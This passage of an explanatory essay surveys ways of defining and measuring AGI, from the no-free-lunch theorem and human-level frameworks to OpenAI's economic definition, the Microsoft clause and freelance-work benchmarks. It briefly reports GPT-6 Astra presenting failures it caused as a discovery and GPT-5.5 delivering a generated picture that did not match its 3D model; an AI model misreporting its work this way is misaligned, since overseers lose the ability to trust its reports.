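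Krakauer reports what look like similar trade-offs in AI. After he removed the main dimension from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. However, the method almost guarantees negative correlations, because it roughly compares each score with the model's own average, and a model can't be above its own average on everything. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25 even if no ability interferes with another. The pairs that are still positively correlated, such as advanced mathematics and graduate-level science, are more informative than the average.

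### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

The second premise, that no finite system can be good at every task, relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. Take a finite set of places to look and a finite set of values that each place could have. A problem, f, assigns a value to every place. Let a₁ and a₂ be any two search methods that never look in the same place twice. Then for any number of looks, m, and any sequence of values, d:

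Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

The sum covers every possible problem and gives each the same weight. Both methods are therefore equally likely to produce any given sequence of values, so they do equally well on average, no matter how those values are scored. A related theorem shows that every learner makes the same proportion of errors on cases it was not trained on, when averaged equally over all possible rules.

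Suppose someone is looking for water at three spots in a row, A, B and C. Each spot is wet or dry, so there are eight possible fields. If they dig at two spots, they find water in six of the eight, whichever two they choose and even if the first result determines where they dig next. If they dig at A and B and then predict C, the rule "C will be the same as B" is right in four fields and the rule "C will be the opposite of B" is right in the other four, so neither is better on average.

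Real ground is different because water usually lies in continuous layers. If neighbouring spots match 80% of the time, the first rule is right 80% of the time and the second only 20%. Search methods are no longer equal either. After finding A dry, the person has a 20% chance of finding water at B but a 32% chance at C, which is further away. The theorem is still true, but its average gives common fields the same weight as fields that hardly ever occur. Weighting all eight fields equally assumes that the results at A and B have no bearing on C, which would make learning impossible.

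The assumption becomes more extreme for larger problems. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe about a million different objects, and there are 2^1,048,576 functions that sort those objects into two classes. Fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these functions has a description shorter than a million bits. Describing almost any of the others more or less requires listing the answer for every object. When Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, they are mostly counting functions like these. Being unable to learn them is hardly a blind spot, since there is nothing to learn except the list of answers.

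LeCun similarly says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, and he concludes that intelligence has to be specialised. That is true, but a system specialised only for problems with some discoverable pattern could still be extremely broad.

Goldfeder and colleagues also give a more practical version of the argument, in which a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This differs from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy and applies even with unlimited computing power. The practical version also assumes that each task needs its own share. But learning arithmetic once helps with bookkeeping, carpentry and physics.

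### The word and the thing

The charge of inconsistency is mainly an objection to the word "general". "General" often means broad within an understood range. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness, but only in people. A definition of AGI that refers to human abilities states the range. LeCun seems to accept that the disagreement is largely about wording. He told James Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with", and he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in all domains.

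Another claim is that specialised systems will outperform broad ones. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on protein structure, and "negative transfer", in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another. Breadth does have these disadvantages, but they vary from case to case. Epoch AI notes that early LLMs, trained only to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised programs on many language tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system might match a specialist by sending each problem to a specialised part of itself. To its user, it would still be one system with broad abilities.

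The other claim is that breadth has to be built ability by ability, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. If so, developers could still make very broad systems, but progress would be expensive, and a system might fail unexpectedly at a task nobody had thought to train it for. Benchmark correlations can't show whether this claim is right. Epoch AI suggests testing whether a model's score on the main dimension predicts its performance on an unusual task, but it is hard to know which tasks are unusual for a model when its training data are secret.

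### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. Such a system is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This measure is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, as they acknowledge, but they reject his view that researchers should compare progress with human intelligence.

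The proposal rightly counts useful abilities that people lack, which a purely human standard would leave out. But SAI is not a more modest goal than AGI. A system that could learn to match people at everything, as efficiently as they do, without surpassing them at anything would be AGI by ARC Prize's definition but not SAI. Testing for SAI would also require the human baselines that Goldfeder and colleagues want to move away from, because its definition compares the system with people.

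Moving from performing tasks to learning them does not avoid the no-free-lunch theorem either, because the theorem also applies to learners. SAI is feasible because it is restricted to tasks that people can do or that are useful. The same restriction would make AGI feasible, and "useful" still needs a definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave to others. Speed of learning is easy to measure on one task, but one system may learn languages faster while another learns manual skills faster. A single score for SAI would therefore depend on the choice of tasks and their weights, as it does for universal intelligence and Chollet's formula.

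Systems can still be compared by breadth despite these objections if breadth is a matter of degree. A program that plays chess and Go is broader than one that plays chess equally well but can't play Go, though neither is general in any interesting sense. It is harder to compare a model that can write software but can't cook with a person who can only do the reverse, because the answer depends on how much weight each skill is given.

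## Human level as the standard

Many researchers use people as the standard for comparing systems with different skills. By this standard, a system is broad if it has most human abilities, and its level depends on how well it performs compared with people. Researchers still have to choose which people to use for comparison, which abilities to test and how to combine the results.

### Levels of AGI

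*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and proposes a grid of levels in place of a single threshold. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. The grid has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance, and is rated as either narrow or general. Above the lowest level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it.

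| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
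| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but performed most other tasks, including mathematics, at the Emerging level. These ratings are now mainly of historical interest, since models have since solved open mathematical problems. The grid still helps sort out disagreements about AGI. Agüera y Arcas considers the first LLMs general, which makes them Emerging AGI on this grid. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's economic definition with Virtuoso AGI, and think Competent AGI best fits many older ideas of AGI.

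They deliberately did not require a system to be conscious, work like a brain, have physical skills or be in use. A system does need metacognition, which for them includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They put autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to supervise even a very capable system closely.

The grid's levels are not precisely defined. A system's level is the performance it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as most, only that they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 85% of tasks would be Competent AGI if the threshold were 80%, but not if it were 90%. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it isn't AGI, which seems stricter than either threshold. They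 published no set of tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the scheme has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks.

Generality is also a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as binary. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses five levels of breadth, and an agent reaches the fourth if it can work in most human cognitive domains. This is an improvement, but an agent's level still depends on how someone divides human thought into domains. Counting arithmetic, algebra and geometry as three domains rather than one would help a system that is good at mathematics.

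### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of mental tests. CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers, with the *g* factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a target, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory. It also has critics, and the paper refers readers to them.

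The definition has ten domains, each worth ten points. A total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
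| Working memory | Say whether two sequences of notes are the same | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the subject of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
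| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, and a developer can't get full marks by training on one dataset. But the total depends on the grader's judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different totals.

In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher in some domains. GPT-5 lost three points for reasoning, a domain that includes abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, and GPT-6.2 solves nearly all the puzzles in the first two ARC-AGI sets. Those results are little evidence of whether newer models would improve on the zero for memory storage. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found a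 similar gap in the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which had been tested on reasoning, science, software and professional work but not directly on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

### Weights and averages

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to prioritize breadth, but say other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights don't follow from CHC theory, since tests differ in how strongly they depend on *g*. Some of the smaller weights are odd. Planning, for example, is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. GPT-5 would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven domains shared the rest, but 48.5% if those three counted for 5% each.

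The type of average matters even more. The published total is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes the whole result zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 for storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%. Its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49%:

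(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 1 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) ≈ 4.9 out of 10

Using an arithmetic mean assumes that a point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in any other. The maximum of ten points per domain limits this, so a model that proves famous theorems scores no higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already got all ten. Using a geometric mean assumes that doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a zero in any domain makes the overall score zero.

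Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that an arithmetic mean hides failures. Both averages are cases of one formula, the generalised mean of n scores s₁ to s_n:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. A p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, the limit at 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get what might be called a coherence score.

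The table shows these averages for GPT-5, for GPT-5 with one point for storage, and for an imaginary system with nine perfect scores and one zero.

| Average | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1 for storage | Nine 10s and a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 57% | 58% | 90% |
| Geometric (p → 0) | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Lowest score (p → −∞) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Coherence (p from −1 to 1) | 22% | 48% | 36% |

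Fourati reports coherence scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 score is slightly higher than in the table, mainly because Fourati replaces zeros with a constant, 10⁻⁶, to keep the formula from breaking down. Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but that figure means very little because it depends on the same constant, and one a thousand times smaller would halve it.

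The coherence score ranks GPT-5 with a single point for storage above a system that is perfect at everything except storage, which is hard to accept as a ranking of overall ability. The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

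The right average depends on how many abilities each task requires. If each task required only one ability, and every ability mattered for equally many tasks, the arithmetic mean would be roughly the share of tasks a system could do. If every task required all ten, a system that scored zero on one could do none of them. Real work falls in between. Managing a project requires remembering what happened last week, but translating a letter does not. Fourati points to studies in which poor working memory limits people's reasoning, but these support penalizing weak working memory, not applying the same penalty to a zero in any domain. A person with profound amnesia may still converse, calculate and reason well, and few people would put her general intelligence at zero.

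Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between 10% and 18%, are closer to its coherence score than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak support because the two scales share only a range of 0 to 100, and GPT-6.2's high score on the same puzzles doesn't show that it has a balanced profile.

### Percentiles from a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues avoid combining results into a single overall score. They object that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave speed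 off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would measure it on every task.

Testers would give the system a range of private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues think a system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

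Their paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when they wrote it. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners, describes an entry on executive functions. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or builds a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided to finish the farm anyway. A second set of games involves battles between creatures whose strengths the player has to discover.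 Some models did badly at these, while five human testers found them trivial. Five testers are far from a representative sample, but the games show how a test can isolate one kind of failure.

### Jagged profiles

GPT-5's scores are jagged, very high in some areas and very low in others. The metaphor comes from a 2023 field experiment, described in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Performance is also uneven on a smaller scale, when a model answers one question correctly and then confidently gets a very similar one wrong. A user who knows only the model's average accuracy can't tell when to rely on it.

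Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, tests for this smaller-scale unevenness. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that it has 544 simple questions on such things as counting and reading, in 136 families of one question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right 92.4% of the time. A model with an independent 98% chance on each question would get all four in a family right about 92% of the time, so a score like this can come from fairly rare mistakes. People miscount too, so whether the model is below human level depends on how consistent people are on the same questions. DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's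 First Exam to test AI reliability*.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) attribute jaggedness to training data. Progress is faster where data and ways of scoring answers are more plentiful. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour, so a model that learns from records of behaviour picks them up poorly. A finished essay, for example, shows little of how its writer noticed and abandoned a bad idea. This explanation fits GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. The zero for memory storage fits less well, because it seems to depend more on design. A model whose settings stay fixed after training can't store new experiences in them, whatever data it was trained on.

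Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such weaknesses with workarounds they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories may keep a very long record of its work in its context, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search for them. They regard these workarounds as expensive and brittle, particularly for work that accumulates over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools as part of the system, so the same model could have a less jagged profile under their framework than under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

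### Which people set the bar

Each framework defines "human level" differently. Morris and colleagues set the standard for Competent AGI at the median adult who has the skill in question. Nobody has more than a small fraction of all human skills, so if the tasks include programming, tax law and Finnish grammar, an ordinary person would fall far short of Competent AGI. This conflicts with Wang's requirement that a definition of intelligence include an ordinary person. Restricting the test to tasks that people can typically do would lower the standard, and Morris and colleagues sometimes write as if they intend this. They are also inconsistent about the comparison group. They call DALL-E 2 an Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although by their own rule it should be compared with people who can draw.

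Hendrycks and colleagues say the standard should be one person rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people. But they add that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, not just someone with a degree. They don't report how many people would reach it. A typical graduate who is slow at mental arithmetic and forgets names would presumably score below 100%, so the definition, taken literally, wouldn't count them as a general intelligence.

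Burnell and colleagues plan to test people, so they would know how people score, but combining percentiles can mislead. They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. If scores follow a normal distribution and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, only about one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, and equally few are below it on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore match or beat only about one person in eleven on all ten, and everyone else would beat it on at least one. Roughly one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

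These figures show that requiring human level in every faculty at once is much stricter than the word "average" suggests, though they don't make the standard wrong. The choice of sample also matters. Burnell and colleagues exclude adults without a secondary education because they want to know how systems will cope with situations that require knowledge people usually gain at school. Excluding them is reasonable for predicting usefulness, but it would be a strange way to decide who or what has general intelligence, since people who left school early clearly have it.

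### Whether a test measures the same trait in a machine

Giving people and machines identical questions makes a comparison fair in one sense, but the scores may still mean different things. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members of either group who have the same amount of a trait get the same score on average. In a simple model like the one for *g*:

score = τ + λ · trait + an unrelated part

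Here τ is the baseline score and λ is how much the score rises with the trait. Invariance requires both to be the same in the two groups. Suppose a recall test has τ = 20 and λ = 10 for people, but τ = 60 and λ = 5 for models, because the word list stays in the model's input. A person and a model who both score 70 then have memory levels of 5 and 2, respectively. A 10-point improvement represents twice as much extra memory in the model as in the person.

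Haznitrama and colleagues' hidden-token game seems to be a real case of this, since it measured memory in people but the use of available information in models. The jaggedness of models' abilities is a more general problem. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from an hour of short tasks because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can rotate shapes in her head, for example, can usually also read a map. The evidence for that inference comes from people, so a model that passes the sampled tasks may still fail on similar ones that the test left out.

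Testers can look for such problems by comparing people and models with the same total score, since the same questions should be hard for both. If a question that nearly all people get right is among the hardest for models, it probably draws on something different in the two groups. Testers also need to know whether scores predict anything outside the test. The contest winner zxsimon points out that decades of research link human test results to professional success, but that there is little comparable evidence for LLMs. zxsimon admits that the prize-winning games don't provide it.

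Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may lack construct validity for computers and that researchers should check this before using them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised them. Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested in several formats and every score reported with an estimate of its uncertainty, and they say that researchers still need to establish how the faculties relate to real work. These precautions would catch many errors caused by particular questions, but they don't show that a high score for attention, for example, reflects the same trait in people and machines. None of the three frameworks includes a test of that.

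This is a smaller problem for someone who wants to know only what a machine can do. A model that recalls a list because the list is in its input does still recall it. But its score doesn't justify concluding that it will also remember a conversation next month, as a person with the same score probably would.

### Which human faculties an AGI needs

None of the three frameworks requires a machine to share human weaknesses, and all of them allow it to calculate faster or know more than any person. They differ more over which human strengths are essential.

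Sight and hearing make up a fifth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. A deaf person could lose most of the ten points for auditory processing without being any less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The same argument seems to apply to at least some of the points for hearing. They could reply that the visual and auditory tasks also test reasoning, such as imagining how a flat shape folds into a cube. But blind people can reason about space too, so a fairer test would offer the same problem in another form.

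Burnell and colleagues are more flexible, stating that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently and that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. LLMs, for instance, receive text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues require only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a human reader does. They also expect machines to have abilities outside their list. One existing example they give is perception by lidar, which maps surroundings with laser light.

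Even so, Burnell and colleagues hold that a system behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is nearly true by definition, since the list is supposed to describe human intelligence. It doesn't follow that such a system must fail at some task people can do, which they present as a hypothesis. For example, a system might forget everything overnight but write excellent notes and reread them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a contortion. Burnell and colleagues could give the system a good mark for memory, because they care how well it keeps track of information, not how it does so. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that such workarounds will break down over weeks of accumulated work. A test lasting several weeks could check this even if people disagree about what counts as memory.

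## Economic value as the standard

A definition of AGI based on paid work doesn't need a list of human faculties. A machine that forgets everything overnight still meets the standard for accounting if it can do an accountant's job from its notes. OpenAI defines AGI this way, and for almost seven years part of its partnership with Microsoft depended on when AGI would arrive.

### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

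In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. His lecture slides on the test list financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine would need a capable body too. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as harder than both the coffee test and Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot takes university classes alongside people and earns a degree. No human could pass the employment test, since nobody can do more than a few of these jobs without retraining.

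OpenAI has used a similar standard since 2018. In its charter, the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different standard, describing AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A machine might outperform a clerk without being smarter, by working all night and never losing a file. A much smarter machine might still be bad at selling houses if buyers didn't trust it.

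### What the charter's wording allows

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. If every job consisted of ten equally long tasks, and machines could do nine in each job, they could do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. Or suppose an economy has 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year, 30 clerks who earn $60,000 and ten lawyers who earn $200,000. A machine that could replace the clerks and lawyers could do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs pay 68% of the wages. Leaving out physical work would raise both figures to 100%. METR and others leave it out of their definitions, but the charter doesn't.

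Economically valuable work also changes over time. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work. Even a self-driving combine harvester wouldn't be AGI, because it couldn't do the jobs people moved into. If the charter refers to a fixed list of today's jobs, machines could meet the standard while most people were doing new kinds of work. If it refers to whatever work people do at the time, the standard changes as the work does. Work tends to fall in price once machines do it cheaply, so it may make up a shrinking share of the economy's value. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, suggest that AI may differ from earlier machines in this respect. The electronic calculator replaced people who calculated for a living but couldn't learn their next jobs, whereas an AI with general cognitive skills perhaps could.

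The word "systems" is ambiguous too. Thousands of specialised programs might together outperform people at most work, even though none of them was general. Nilsson wanted instead to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, requires performance "across a wide range of domains". It resembles OpenAI's, but a system only has to match people rather than outperform them, and it doesn't have to be highly autonomous. A model that did most work as well as people, but under constant supervision, could therefore meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's.

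The word "outperform" also leaves open whether a machine has to be cheaper as well as better. The charter concerns what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them, but ability is hard to establish without looking at use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that economic definitions can't be used to judge present systems without evidence that machines are replacing labour. Such evidence can overstate or understate a machine's ability. Licensing laws may keep a capable machine out of a profession, while a company may replace its support staff with a worse chatbot to save money. The computer scientist Ernest Davis adds that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of taking over the tasks people did. Email, for example, reduced the need for postal workers even though it can't deliver parcels.

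### The Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. Willison points out that such a contract needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter.

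The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the previous year on when OpenAI would have AGI. It would need to have developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This makes sense as a condition for ending an investor's rights, because it lets the investor get paid first, but it is a poor definition of intelligence. A very good advertising system might earn $100 billion without being able to do anything else. If several companies had equally capable general systems, competition could keep any of them from earning that much.

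In October 2025, the companies changed the terms so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion, and access to its technology through 2032, including any AGI models. A verdict confirming AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. The panel reduced the conflict of interest over who decides whether AGI has been reached, but the companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same.

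They dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. OpenAI will now share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the timing to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. The companies may therefore have had reasons for renegotiating other than the difficulty of defining AGI, but they did replace a disputed concept with dates and a cap, which are much easier to check. OpenAI also published new principles that month, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on a future AGI than the charter.

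A definition isn't wrong just because its author profits from it. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, and recommends asking who wrote the definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who can revise it. The Microsoft clause suggests another danger, which is that people who need an enforceable verdict may choose a criterion accountants can measure, even if it has little to do with what the word originally meant.

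### Performance on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, music, data analysis and web games. Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other about 94% of the time.

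At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so the success rate again depends on whether one counts projects or money. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files, eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or pictures of a house whose appearance changed between views. Agents did better at editing audio, designing logos and writing reports.

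| System | Date of result | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

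Better test conditions explain part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. But the models have clearly improved as well. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same setup, though it had a larger budget because it cost more to run.

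The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or to test a game as it runs. This is another example of a jagged profile, and it makes the length of a job a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

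Someone also has to check the work. GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures from the model. It delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that came from an image generator and didn't match the model. An automated judge that couldn't reliably operate the software credited GPT-5.5 with completing 17.9% of projects, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. Failed attempts also cost money. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, so if it had always spent the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking. Mazeika and colleagues estimate how much AI could lower the cost of the whole set of projects, but their formula leaves out the cost of checking and of failed attempts.

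### From projects to jobs

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform. It leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client. Other tests of economic value use different kinds of work and give very different results. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the best AI scores on the index and two other tests. AI succeeded on 4% of projects in the index and 30% of tasks in APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. It matched or beat professionals on 74% of tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations and consists mostly of research and writing. Anyone who took GDPval as representative could have concluded that AI already matched or outperformed people at most valuable work.

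Brand and Burnham reject that conclusion because the tasks are too self-contained. Employees must find out what their manager wants, deal with interruptions and remember company policy, whereas these tests mostly supply everything the model needs. High scores would probably mean that workers spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Which work a test should include also depends on its purpose. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to have the most impact, such as chip design and biology, and left out government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but it can't show whether those models can do most kinds of work.

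Epoch AI tested models in a setting closer to employment by giving six of them 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

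*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which included newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model can average 82% and still finish few tasks. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in about 14% of attempts.

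These results may make the models look less useful than they are. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove tasks that models have mastered, the models will keep failing nearly all the remaining tasks. The tasks also come from one small research organisation. Even so, a system that completes 41% of freelance projects but none of these tasks to an employee's standard is probably much closer to replacing a freelancer on some projects than to replacing a researcher.

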